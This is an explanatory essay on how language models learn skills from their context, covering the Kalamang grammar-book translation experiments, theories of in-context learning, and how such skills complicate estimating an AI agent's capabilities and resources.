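# Skills that language models learn from their context, and how to count them when measuring an AI agent's power

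## Skills read from a prompt, and why they complicate measuring an AI agent's power

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, a few characters at a time, using patterns learned from an enormous body of writing. Training fixes those patterns, and using the model after release does not change them. Yet the model can often do a task it failed a minute earlier once someone gives it the right instructions or examples. Researchers call this in-context learning. It is useful because a company can give a model the company's manual instead of paying to train a new model. But it also makes it harder to measure how much an AI system can do, because part of the answer depends on the text the system has just been given.

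Kalamang has about 200 speakers, and its first grammar came out only in 2022, so Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, assume that it was absent from language models' training data. The resources they list for the language are a 500-page grammar, a dictionary with over 3,000 definitions and some 3,000 sentences with English translations. Shaw, Mee and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book*, tested Kalamang translation on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken. Without help, it scored 17.4 on chrF, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how far the character sequences in a translation overlap with those in a reference translation. With the grammar and a set of translated sentences in its prompt, it scored 58.2. In an earlier study, a human linguist working from reference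 materials scored 57.0.

Those figures somewhat overstate how well the method works. Aycock and colleagues note that the standard Kalamang test sentences are few, short and easy. When Shaw and colleagues repeated the exercise with Kanuri, a Central African language with millions of speakers, GPT-4.1 stayed between about 18 and 33 even with the books in its prompt. Still, the Kalamang score rose substantially, from 17.4 to 58.2, without any change to the model itself.

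### What stays fixed and what changes

During a session, a model's weights stay fixed while its context changes. The weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model responds to any input. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that made in-context learning famous, has 175 billion of them. The context is all the text that the model has received or produced in the current session. Models take in text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and the context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can take in at once. The Kanuri grammar that Shaw and colleagues used has 373 pages and came to more than 300,000 tokens, or roughly 800 per page.

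Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, compare a released model to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but cannot form new lasting ones. Nothing in the context ever reaches the weights. Whatever a model gains from a document therefore lasts only while the document, or something derived from it, remains in the context. (A developer can of course retrain the model, or let it save notes and load them again later, but neither happens by itself.)

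The term in-context learning spread with GPT-3. At the time, developers usually adapted a model to a task by fine-tuning it, which meant changing its weights by training it further on thousands of examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) left the weights alone and put the examples in the prompt. Each worked example is called a "shot". A zero-shot test gives the model only an instruction in ordinary language, a one-shot test adds one example, and a few-shot test adds as many as the context window will hold, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3. An earlier model had also worked from its prompt in 2019, but it did so badly, scoring 4% on one set of factual questions. GPT-3 did far better, and the gap between its zero-shot and few-shot results tended to be wider in larger versions of the model.

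Some of the tests used made-up words. After reading that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, GPT-3 produced a sentence about two people who "screeghed at each other for several minutes". The sentence is awkward, but it recognizably uses the verb, in a past tense that the prompt hadn't included.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on In-context Learning*, define in-context learning with a formula. A model M gives each candidate answer y a score f_M(y, C, x), where x is the question and C is the demonstration set, which contains k worked examples and sometimes an instruction. The prediction is the y with the highest score. Changing C can change the prediction without changing M. Their definition covers only worked examples. Shaw and colleagues, like others who test models on reference books, use the term for any material in the context that improves performance. This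 wider usage is the relevant one for agents, which read manuals at least as often as sets of examples.

GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, about two and a half pages of the Kanuri grammar, so nobody could have run the Kalamang experiment on it with the whole book. In 2024 Aycock and colleagues could still single out a Google model because its window of one million tokens was much larger than its rivals'. By late 2026 that size had become ordinary. NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window* gives the figure, counting input and output together, for a model that Google launched on 18 November. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) gives the same size for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released nine days earlier. A window of this size would fit three grammars as long as the Kanuri one, and at list prices filling it with input costs $3 on the Google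 model and $8 on Anthropic's. The young company Subquadratic is selling a model specifically on the size of its window, as Dotson (2026) reported in *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model to bring low-cost, ultra-long-context reasoning to agents*.

A model that can fit a book in its context window won't necessarily use it well. Google reports that Gemini 4 Neon scored 95.2% on a test of reasoning over 256,000 to one million tokens. That is encouraging, but it is the vendor's own figure and covers only one kind of test.

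### A fact, a cue or a rule

Text in a model's context can help it in at least three ways, which are easy to confuse because they all raise its score.

In the simplest case, the prompt supplies a fact. A model with a shop's price list in its context can tell a customer what a kettle costs. The model could already read a table and quote a figure from it, but it didn't have the price. If the shop changes the price, the same procedure works on the new list.

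Or the text may cue a task that the model can already do. Given a bare film review with no instruction, a model has little indication of what to do and may well continue the review. If three other reviews come first, each followed by "positive" or "negative", the model will label the fourth. Three examples could not teach it to judge the tone of a review, but they indicate which of its abilities the user wants. Some of GPT-3's few-shot gains probably came from cues like this. On a set of general-knowledge questions it scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several, and the examples can hardly have contained the answers to the other questions.

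The remaining possibility is that the context supplies a rule or procedure the model did not have, such as how Kalamang marks the object of a verb or which commands a firm's in-house control system uses. Without that material, the model fails however clearly the user explains the task.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, gave the last two their usual names. Task recognition is using the context to pick out a task that the model could already do. Task learning is using it to work out a mapping from inputs to answers that the model did not have. Their formal test for pure recognition is whether the pairing of inputs and labels matters:

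p(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

The left side is the probability of answer y to question x when the prompt shows which label belongs to which example. The right side is the probability of the same answer when the prompt contains the same inputs and labels but doesn't show how they are paired. If the two sides are equal, the examples served only to identify the task.

Pan and colleagues tried to separate the two abilities by testing three families of models on 16 classification datasets under three conditions. The first used correct labels. The second used random labels, so that only recognition could help. The third replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols, reassigned them for each prompt, and removed any wording that gave the task away, so a model could succeed only by working out which symbol stood for which class. With random labels, performance stayed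 roughly flat as models grew and were given more examples, though even a model with 350 million weights beat chance by about ten points after eight examples. With arbitrary symbols, small models did poorly and large ones improved steadily with more examples. Given 16 examples, two of the largest models did as well with symbols as with correct labels.

All of those models are old and small by the standards of 2026, so the thresholds mean little now. But the two abilities respond differently to model size and to the number of examples, so they are probably not the same ability. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) also report, in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, that the two compete during training, and that in-context learning is worse where they compete more.

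A model learns a new skill in the strong sense only when its context supplies a rule or procedure it lacked. A fact gives an existing procedure something to work on, and a cue selects an existing procedure, so neither adds a skill. Under a looser definition that is easier to test, a model acquires a skill if it succeeds at a task with certain material in its context and fails without it. This definition is too broad, because it includes a model that failed only because the request was vague. To test for the strong sense, an experimenter has to try a clear instruction alone first, then vary the material to see which part the result depends on.

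Even then, learning a task can be hard to distinguish from recognizing one. Pan and colleagues concede that a large model may handle arbitrary symbols by mapping them back to concepts from its training, which would make their task learning "an advanced form" of recognition. Brown and colleagues had earlier left the question open, describing a spectrum from recognizing a familiar task to learning one entirely afresh. They guessed that invented words lay near the fresh end, while translation, for languages like French and German, "clearly must be learned during pretraining". Practitioners have been less careful about the distinction. *The Prompt Report* (2024) observes that they often say "in-context learning" when they mean that a model appears to be learning a new task.

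Translating Kalamang is hard to place on that spectrum. The word list is a few thousand facts. The grammar states rules, but Aycock and colleagues trace almost all of the improvement to its example sentences rather than its explanations. The model's weights already contained English, a general grasp of how languages work, and some aptitude for using reference books. That aptitude can apparently be trained separately. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) call it a "meta-skill" in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*. By training for it, they raised a small model's average from 18 to 27 chrF on five languages that it had not trained on, with the same kind of reference material in the prompt before and after.

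### Two lists, and an entry that fits neither well

An agent is a model that acts over many steps towards a goal by running programs, sending messages and perhaps spending money. A developer might want to limit its power through the permissions they grant, and a researcher might do so by adding a training penalty that increases with the power the agent gathers. Both need an estimate of that power. Whether they use a formula or a checklist, the estimate is usually based on a list of what the agent can do and a list of what it holds.

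The first list contains capabilities, which are things the agent can reliably do under stated conditions if it tries. The second contains held resources, which are things the agent can use and could lose, be denied or pass on, such as a bank balance, a password or a document. Most things are easy to classify. Fluency in French is a capability, and a thousand dollars is a resource. An acquired skill is harder to classify because it has features of both.

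Suppose a firm uses an agent to handle invoices and gives it read access to a shared drive. The drive also contains the manual for the building's door locks, which use a command language that appears in no model's training data. On Monday, a tester asks the agent to write a command that opens a door, and it fails. On Tuesday, the agent reads the manual during another job, and for the rest of that session it could write the command. On Wednesday, a new session starts with an empty context, and the agent can no longer write the command, though the manual is still on the drive.

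An auditor could carefully list an agent's capabilities and its holdings and still miss a skill the agent could learn from a manual on a drive it can read. After Monday's test, the auditor records door locks as outside the agent's capabilities. The inventory of holdings includes an email account and read access to the drive, but not what the files on the drive would enable the agent to do. If the auditor notices the manual and enters it on both lists, it counts twice, and the agent looks more powerful than an identical one whose auditor entered it once.

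If a skill that an agent reads from its prompt counts as a capability, then the "stated conditions" of a test must include what the agent has read. A tester who cares about the worst case has to try the agent with every manual it could plausibly find, which is a very long list if the agent has web access.

Counting the manual as a resource suggests different controls. The firm could restrict the manual, log who opens it, and take it away, as it would with a password. An audit of resources would also check whether the agent had given a copy to another agent. But reading would then count as acquiring a resource, so a penalty on acquiring resources would penalize an agent for reading the documentation for its own job.

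The choice also affects when the agent's power counts as having increased. It might have gone up when the firm granted access to the drive, or on Tuesday when the manual entered the context, or at neither point, if the estimate already included everything the agent could learn from files within its reach. A penalty applied when the agent reads a manual gives it a reason not to read manuals, while a penalty applied when the firm grants access doesn't affect what the agent does with the drive afterwards.

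Comparisons between agents also depend on what is counted. Counting only documents would give Šnajdr and colleagues' model the same rating before and after its training, even though its score rose from 18 to 27 chrF. GPT-4.1 scored 58.2 with the Kalamang materials and 17.4 without them, but its rating would not change if only weights were counted.

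## Theory and small trained models: what can be learned with the weights fixed

Whether a skill read from a prompt belongs mostly to the model or mostly to the document depends partly on how the model uses the document. Theorists have two main accounts of this. In the first, the model learns a stock of tasks during training, and the prompt only helps it find the right one. In the second, the model acquires a general method of learning during training and applies it to whatever the prompt contains. If the first account were completely right, no manual could give an agent a skill that its weights lacked, and an auditor could in principle list everything the agent might do, whereas under the second account no such list would be complete.

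### Picking a task from a stock

Ordinary documents are consistent. A biography that opens with a name and a nationality will probably go on to an occupation, so a model predicts the next word better if it can tell that the text is a biography. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argued in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that in-context learning is a by-product of learning to recognize the kind of document. A prompt that lists Einstein as German and Gandhi as Indian, then stops after "Marie Curie was", differs from a biography because it jumps from one person to the next. But it resembles one enough for a model to continue with "Polish".

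Their theory gives each document a hidden "concept" and writes the model's prediction as an average over concepts:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

Inside the integral, p(output | concept, prompt) is the prediction that someone who knew the concept would make, and p(concept | prompt) is the probability of that concept given the prompt. A model that predicted its training text perfectly would have to give the same answers as this formula, even though nobody programs the formula into it and it may compute them differently.

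Suppose a model's training text contained many word lists, of which 99% paired English words with Spanish and 1% paired them with Galician. The two languages share much of their vocabulary, so a single pair is only modest evidence of which one a list uses. If each pair in the prompt is three times as likely in a Galician list as in a Spanish one, then by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds for Galician by three, and after n pairs the odds are (0.01 / 0.99) × 3ⁿ.

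| Pairs in the prompt | Odds for Galician | Probability of Galician |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 3 | 0.27 | 21% |
| 4 | 0.82 | 45% |
| 5 | 2.45 | 71% |
| 10 | 596 | 99.8% |

After four pairs, Spanish is still slightly more likely than Galician, so a model that follows the more likely task answers in Spanish. After the fifth pair, Galician is more likely, and the model answers in Galician with no change to its weights.

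Now suppose the prompt contains Kalamang pairs, but Kalamang appeared in none of the training lists. Its prior probability is zero, and multiplying by three leaves it at zero, however many pairs the prompt contains. The model would keep choosing between Spanish and Galician, although neither fits the pairs well.

Xie and colleagues tested the theory on artificial text. They built five concepts, each a set of probabilities for moving between hidden states that emit visible symbols, and generated 1,000 documents with about 10 million tokens in total. They trained small networks on these documents, then tested them on prompts with up to 64 examples. With 64 examples and a vocabulary of 50 symbols, a four-layer transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, reached 60% accuracy, and a sixteen-layer one reached 85%. An LSTM, an older type of network, reached 96%, perhaps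 because it resembles the process that generated the data, so the ranking is a poor guide to real language. Extra examples in the prompt didn't help networks trained on only one concept. The four-layer transformer also failed on five concepts that it had not trained on, as expected from the zero-prior argument.

Rearranging the same four examples changed the network's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, although the multiplication by three described above gives the same result in any order.

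Xie and colleagues' main guarantee holds only with infinitely many examples and a perfectly trained model. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) removed both restrictions in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*. Under their definition, a set of tasks is learnable in context if, for any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, one fixed model comes within ε of the lowest achievable error on every task in the set with probability at least 1 − δ, given enough training text and enough examples in the prompt. The set is *efficiently* learnable if the required amounts of training text and examples grow no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ.

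They prove that efficient learning happens when the training text is a mixture of tasks that meets a few conditions. The text before a line break must be nearly independent of the text after it, and no token may have zero probability. The tasks must differ enough from one another, and the right answer must be clearly more probable than the alternatives. Every task must also have a prior probability above some positive minimum.

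The proof uses the same multiplication as the Galician example. Wies and colleagues compare the probability of the whole prompt under the right task with its probability under each wrong one. Because the examples are independent, their effects multiply, and the wrong tasks' share of the average shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate. Once the right task dominates the average, the model gives that task's answer.

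A rarer task therefore needs only a few more examples, because the number required depends on the logarithm of the prior. In the word-list case, a language ten times rarer than Galician would take over at the seventh pair instead of the fifth. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes a later result that also involves a logarithm. It bounds the error for one type of model by log(N)/τ, where N is the number of components in the mixture and τ is the context length.

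The theorem still holds with randomly flipped labels in the prompt, because the inputs alone can identify the task. Pan and colleagues use a similar setup to test for pure recognition. Wies and colleagues conclude that, under these conditions, the examples mostly help the model recognize its task and teach it little new.

That conclusion follows partly from the set-up, because the theorem concerns tasks already in the training mixture and the prompt only had to identify one. The theorem shows that recognition could explain much of few-shot learning, but not that models can't do more than recognize tasks. Wies and colleagues leave tasks outside the mixture as an open question, and they cite experiments in which models seem to learn them.

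A task's prior also depends on how broadly the task is defined. "Translate from Kalamang" has a prior of zero, but the training text may have included many examples of "translate from whatever language this reference book describes", in which case Kalamang is just new content for a familiar task. Xie and colleagues similarly suggest that a model might cope with an unseen combination of meaning and syntax if it had learned general operations such as copying and reordering. But a task as general as "do what the book describes" is hard to distinguish from a method of learning.

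### Running a learning method inside the network

The clearest demonstrations that a network can contain such a method use regression, which means estimating a numerical rule from examples. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) used a new list w of 20 random numbers for every prompt. Each input x was also a list of 20 random numbers, and its output was y = w·x, found by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The network was given several input-output pairs and had to predict the output for one more input. Because every w came from a continuous range, the network had essentially no chance of getting the same w twice, so a stored list of tasks would have been of little use.

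*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) describes this recipe as "learning a learning algorithm" from data. Training adjusts the weights until they hold a procedure that works across the family of functions. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) notes that when the supply of functions is unlimited, the learned procedure is ridge regression, a standard method for fitting a linear rule to noisy data.

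A transformer can learn from its context with fixed weights because of attention, the operation that combines information from different places in the context. Each position in the context has a "key" and a "value", and the position that needs a prediction has a "query". The network multiplies the query by each key to get a score, then adds up the values in proportion to their scores. The simplified "linear" version uses the raw scores. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) gives weights with which one layer of linear attention performs exactly one step of gradient descent, the error-reducing procedure that developers use to train networks.

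A small case shows how. The prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and asks for the output that goes with 3. The hidden rule is doubling, so the answer is 6. Gradient descent starts from the guess w = 0 and corrects it in proportion to the errors:

new w = old w + η Σ (yᵢ − old w · xᵢ) xᵢ

With a step size η of 0.1, the new w is 0.1 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 1, so the prediction for 3 is 3. Attention gives the same prediction without computing w. The query is 3, the keys are 1 and 2, the values are 2 and 4, and the layer computes 0.1 × [2×(1×3) + 4×(2×3)] = 3.

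The layer also updates the positions that hold the examples by subtracting what the current guess explains, which replaces the original outputs with errors of 1 and 2. The next layer repeats the operation on those errors and adds 1.5 to the prediction, making 4.5. A third layer brings it to 5.25, and further layers would bring it closer to 6. If the prompt had contained a tripling rule, the same weights would have produced predictions approaching 9. So the weights hold the procedure, while the estimate of the rule exists only in the intermediate numbers of a single run through the network, called a forward pass.

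This is a construction, and a trained network needn't resemble it. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* reports that the weights of small trained networks did match it, after the researchers allowed for different settings that amount to the same computation. According to the summary in *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (2025), networks with several layers did somewhat better than plain gradient descent by correcting for the curvature of the error. But that paper also expresses doubt that plain self-attention suits general tasks. Wies and colleagues object that the constructions don't explain why training on natural text would produce such weights, and Raventós and colleagues also wanted more evidence that trained transformers match the constructions. The regression results establish that a forward pass can contain learning, but not that a language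 model's forward pass does.

Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, used a task slightly closer to predicting text. They generated random automata, simple machines that produce strings by moving between states and emitting a symbol at each move. Each automaton had 4 to 12 states and an alphabet of 4 to 18 symbols. A prompt contained 10 to 20 strings from one automaton, and the network had to predict each next symbol. The researchers trained networks on 150 to 40,000 such prompts and tested them on automata that had not appeared in training. Transformers inferred the new languages considerably better than the other types of network did, although no single-layer network managed it.

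The researchers then examined an eight-layer transformer to see how it did this:

1. Attention in layers 2 and 3 draws on the previous position. Together, the two layers give each position a record of the two symbols before it.
2. Layer 5 finds earlier places in the prompt where the latest two symbols also occurred. If the text now ends in "nh", attention goes to whatever followed "nh" before.
3. Other evidence suggests that the network turns these matches into frequencies, blends them with the frequencies for shorter sequences, and predicts accordingly.

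This is a real but fairly crude way of learning a new language from examples. Akyürek and colleagues compared predictions using a distance that is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for completely different ones. A twelve-layer transformer's predictions were 0.21 from those of a simple count of three-symbol sequences and 0.36 from the true language. Attention also did not pick out symbols that the automaton had emitted from the same state, though one might expect it to if the network were reconstructing the automaton. The evidence is mixed, however, since the researchers could partly recover the automaton's states from the network's internal numbers. A model can therefore become competent in a new language by tracking which symbols tend to follow which, with at best a partial representation of the rules that generate it. The same mechanism seems useful for ordinary text. When the researchers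 built it into networks with 340 million weights, the networks' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, fell by up to 6.7%.

### From memorized tasks to general ones

Akyürek and colleagues' networks handled unseen automata, but Xie and colleagues' network failed on unseen concepts, even though the two kinds of artificial language are mathematically close. One difference is that Xie and colleagues trained on five concepts and Akyürek and colleagues on up to 40,000 automata. Among other differences, only Akyürek and colleagues trained their networks on prompts of the same form as the test.

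Raventós and colleagues isolated the effect of the number of training tasks. They used regression with eight numbers in w, up to 16 examples per prompt, and random noise in the outputs. They fixed a list of M tasks in advance, each with its own w, and chose the task for every training prompt from that list instead of drawing a new w each time. They then tested the network on tasks that were not on the list.

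The advantage of regression is that the best possible strategies are known exactly. For a network that has memorized the list, the best estimate is a weighted average of the stored w's, with each one's weight proportional to

exp(−(1/2σ²) Σⱼ (yⱼ − w·xⱼ)²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. This is the Galician calculation again, with M tasks that have equal priors. A stored w that fits the examples badly gets almost no weight, and a w that isn't on the list gets none. For new tasks, the best strategy is ridge regression, which computes w from the examples alone:

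w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here X holds the inputs in the prompt, y holds their outputs and I is the identity matrix. The list of training tasks doesn't appear in the formula.

With up to about 64 tasks on the list, an eight-layer transformer behaved like the memorizer, doing very well on the listed tasks and poorly on others. With longer lists it behaved more like ridge regression, and with 32,768 tasks it did about as well as ridge regression on new tasks. This is surprising because the network was trained only to do well on the listed tasks, where memorizing would have scored better.

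The researchers also varied the amount of training for each length of task list. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more training made the network more like the memorizer and worse at new tasks. Above it, more training made the network more like ridge regression. Doubling the number of entries in w roughly doubled the threshold, whereas the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of entries. So the network did not need to train on tasks covering the whole space.

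Raventós and colleagues took this as evidence against the Bayesian account, because an ideal Bayesian whose prior was the list of training tasks would have kept to that list. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, reply that this conclusion depends on the prior. Ridge regression is also exact Bayesian inference, but its prior is spread over every possible w, so no task is ruled out in advance and enough examples can always lead to a new one. The two accounts are therefore closer than they look, since Bayesian inference over a short list is recognition, but over a continuous space of rules it does what most people would call learning.

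Wurgaft and colleagues also tried to explain why a network ends up with one prior or the other. They studied regression, a classification task, and a task of estimating the mix of balls in an urn. In their theory, the network's prediction is a blend in which the memorizing strategy has share s and the general strategy has share 1 − s:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−η)), with η = γN^(1−α)ΔL − C

N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much better memorizing predicts the training data, and C is the extra complexity of the memorizing strategy, which has to store every task. The constants γ and α, and a third that shapes C, are fitted to the network's behaviour. Early in training N is small, so C dominates and the network adopts the simpler, general strategy. As N grows, the better fit of memorizing can outweigh its complexity, and the network may lose its ability to handle new tasks. A longer list of training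 tasks makes memorizing more complex and delays this change.

With only those three constants, the theory accounted for 97% of the variation in the trained networks' predictions in regression (R² = 0.97) and matched their predictions 92% of the time in classification. But Wurgaft and colleagues tested this fit only on sequences from the training tasks, and in settings where two strategies explain nearly all of the networks' behavior. Two strategies are unlikely to explain that much in language.

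Their results also conflict with the idea of a fixed threshold. In the urn task, networks trained on many tasks still drifted slowly towards memorizing, whereas Raventós and colleagues had found that with enough variety, further training only helped. A threshold might therefore depend partly on when the experimenters stopped training. But Raventós and colleagues also trained a smaller network for four times as long without moving its threshold, and Wurgaft and colleagues' own formula allows the drift to take arbitrarily long when the two strategies give nearly the same answers. It is unclear whether networks trained on many tasks would eventually memorize if trained for very long, but both groups agree that variety favours general solutions.

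These numbers are hard to apply to language models because web text doesn't come divided into tasks, and Raventós and colleagues say it is unclear how to sort it into tasks and measure their variety. They suggest that a moderate threshold may mean models can solve many language tasks quite unlike their training text. The variety of the web makes this plausible, but it is a conjecture.

A grammar book also differs greatly from the prompts in all of these experiments, which consist of data in a format the network was trained on or something close to it. A grammar states rules in prose, and a translator has to find the relevant ones and combine them for each sentence. Experiments on small networks can show that fixed weights can hold a method of learning and which training conditions favour one, but not whether a frontier model with a book in its context uses such a method or does something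 simpler, such as looking up similar examples. Some evidence on long prompts suggests the simpler process.

### When the weights displace the context

A network that can learn from its context won't always do so. It can also store answers in its weights during training, which researchers call in-weight learning, and then ignore the prompt. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, modelled the choice as a mixture:

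f = α·g + (1 − α)·h

The predictor g uses only the question and what the weights have stored about it, while h uses only the labels in the context. The mixing weight α can differ for every input, and training pushes it towards whichever predictor makes smaller errors on that input. The error of g falls each time the training data repeat an input, but the error of h cannot fall below a certain level, because irrelevant examples in the context always add some error. The theory therefore predicts that a network will rely on its context for rare material, then switch to its weights once it has seen that material often enough.

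To check this, Chan and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to classify artificial items into ten classes. Five common classes supplied 90% of the questions, and five rare ones supplied the rest. One labelled example preceded each question, and 90% of the time it came from the same class as the question. At test time they shifted all the labels by one place, so a network that relied on its weights would give the old label and one that used the example would give the new one.

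At a moderate noise level, the networks learned to use the context, then stopped using it as the training set grew towards a million items. They stopped sooner for common classes than for rare ones, so for a while the same network used its weights for the common classes and its context for the rare ones. With twice as much noise, memorizing never became reliable, and the networks kept using the context. Raising the number of rare classes from 5 to 95 delayed the switch from context to weights but didn't prevent it. The same pattern appeared with images of handwritten characters from 20 common classes and 1,603 rare ones.

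If language models behave similarly, context should matter most for material that training rarely covered, which is encouraging for learning from documents like the Kalamang grammar. Models are more likely to have trouble using a document that contradicts something they have memorized. Chan and colleagues ran a small test of this with Gemini Nano 1, an old Google model with 1.8 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on eight questions about where people live, one of which taught it that Kaitlyn lives in Kingston. Then they put a different, invented city in the prompt and asked again. The original model always gave the city in the prompt, but the fine-tuned model sometimes gave the memorized one, and even when it didn't, the memorized answer had become more probable. We can't tell from eight questions and one small model how common this is. But for the same reason, an agent whose training data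 included an old edition of a manual might fail to learn a changed procedure from the new edition, even with the right page in its context.

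## Controlled experiments: translating a language from a grammar book

Researchers find out which parts of a document a language model relies on by removing parts of it and measuring how far the model's performance falls, a method called ablation. Grammar books suit this method because researchers can separate the example sentences from the prose that explains the rules. If a model does much worse without the explanations, it was probably applying the rules it read. If it does much worse without the examples, it was probably working from those, as the small networks did with their input-output pairs.

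### The Kalamang test

Most of this work uses a 2023 test called Machine Translation from One Book. The book is Eline Visser's grammar of Kalamang, a Papuan language spoken in the Karas Islands of eastern Indonesia. Kalamang is almost absent from training data. NLP News' *True Zero-shot MT* lists as further advantages that it has no close relative with many speakers and that it uses the Latin alphabet. The Kalamang-speaking community also gave permission to use its data.

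Besides the grammar, the test supplies a word list with about 3,800 entries and a set of translated sentences (375 pairs according to *Cartridges* (2025), 400 according to Aycock and colleagues). The model's prompt contains some or all of this material and a sentence to translate into or out of Kalamang. Each direction has only 50 test sentences.

Some studies score translations with chrF, which counts only shared character sequences. Others use chrF++, which also counts shared words and word pairs. Aycock and colleagues prefer chrF++ because it depends more on word order. The two metrics give different scores for the same translation, so the chrF++ scores from Aycock and colleagues aren't directly comparable with the chrF scores in other studies.

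Both scales can give a good translation a low score. *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (Pei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Manchu, a language of northeast China. A model wrote "From this point forward, wild animals are abundant", and the reference was "From there onwards beasts were plentiful". The meaning is nearly the same, but the chrF score was 24.

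One short Kalamang sentence shows what a translator has to learn:

| bal | se | sor=at | koraru |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | already | fish + object marker | bite |

It means "The dog has bitten the fish". A translator needs the words for dog, fish and bite. They also need to know that the verb comes last, that *=at* marks the thing acted on, and that *se* marks the action as complete. Kalamang has no definite article, so the translator has to add "the" twice when translating into English and drop it when translating into Kalamang.

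The grammar explains *=at* in prose meant for linguists. A noun takes it "when it is the last constituent of the object NP" (noun phrase). Another example in the book, *ma sontum lenget=at merengguen* ("He gathered the village people"), also has *=at* on the object and the verb at the end, so a model could infer both rules from the two sentences without reading the explanation. It could also produce "The dog gathered the village people" without using any rules, by replacing *ma* ("he") with *bal* ("dog"). The result would probably be correct Kalamang, and no one could tell from a test score which method the model had used.

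### Google's claim for Gemini 1.5

The researchers who built the test used shortened material because the context windows of 2023 were too small for the book. Their best reported score for translation into Kalamang was 45.8 chrF. In 2024 Google put the entire grammar into the context of Gemini 1.5 Pro. According to Shaw and colleagues, the model scored 59.1, slightly above the human score of 57.0.

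The human was Garrett Tanzer, the test's first author. According to NLP News, he read the grammar for more than ten hours and then worked on the translations over several weeks, using the sentence pairs and the internet for reference. So "human-level" here means the level of one determined beginner, and a fluent speaker would presumably do far better.

About a week after the result, NLP News called it "an impressive feat" but called for comparisons with fine-tuning and with prompts containing only retrieved passages. Aycock and colleagues later raised other problems. Tanzer may have learned from the test sentences as he went along, and Google had him rate the model's translations alongside his own. No one had separated the effect of the book's explanations from that of its examples, and this last problem also applies to Gemini 1.5's successors.

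### What the book contributed

Aycock and colleagues split the grammar into its examples and its explanations and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper version of Google's model. They merged the two sets of test sentences into one set of 100. The table shows the model's chrF++ scores. "Coverage" is the share of distinct words in the Kalamang reference translations that appear in the prompt.

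| Material in the prompt | Length (thousands of words) | Coverage | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The book's explanations | 81 | 35% | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The book's examples | 18 | 41% | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 100 | 46% | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Word list | 9 | 54% | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| A few of the book's sentences, chosen for each test sentence | 0.9 | 46% | 38.9 | 33.4 |
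| Whole book, word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 113 | 72% | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| The same without the book's explanations | 29 | 75% | 40.7 | 46.6 |

The examples make up less than a fifth of the book's text but provide most of its value for translation. Translations into English were slightly better with the examples alone than with the examples and explanations together. A firm that wanted to keep its model from translating Kalamang would achieve little by withholding the explanations if the model could still read the example sentences on a shared drive.

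Explanations alone still doubled the score from 11.0 to 22.6, but the gain may have come from vocabulary rather than from applying rules, because the explanations are full of Kalamang words. The passage on *=at*, for instance, gives the meanings of *leng* ("village") and *lenget* ("villager"). Even with the examples removed, the text contained 35% of the words that the model needed.

The whole book scored 3.6 chrF points higher than the examples for translation into Kalamang. Part of this gap seems to come from messy formatting, because the score for the examples rose to 33.7 when the researchers tidied them and kept the linguist's word-by-word labels. The remaining difference of 0.7 is too small to matter, since research cited by Aycock and colleagues found that two systems must differ by about three points before 90% of people agree on which is better.

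They also tried to predict each score from coverage alone, by fitting a straight line to the results of 17 different prompts. Their published figures for translation into Kalamang give roughly this line:

score ≈ 14.4 + 0.37 × coverage (in %)

Vocabulary coverage accounted for 84% of the variation in scores for translation into Kalamang and 87% for translation into English. Aycock and colleagues conclude that the grammar book's explanations help only by adding vocabulary.

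Their figures support a weaker conclusion, that vocabulary matters a great deal but so does how easily the model can find a relevant example. The line predicts a gap of 1.6 points between the whole book and its examples alone, less than half of the actual 3.6. Three of the 17 prompts contained no Kalamang words at all, and without them coverage explains only about 57% of the variation in scores for translation into Kalamang. Two prompts had the same coverage, 46.3%, but the one with all of the book's example sentences, without labels, scored 26.6, while the one with only the examples that shared words with the sentence to translate scored 38.9.

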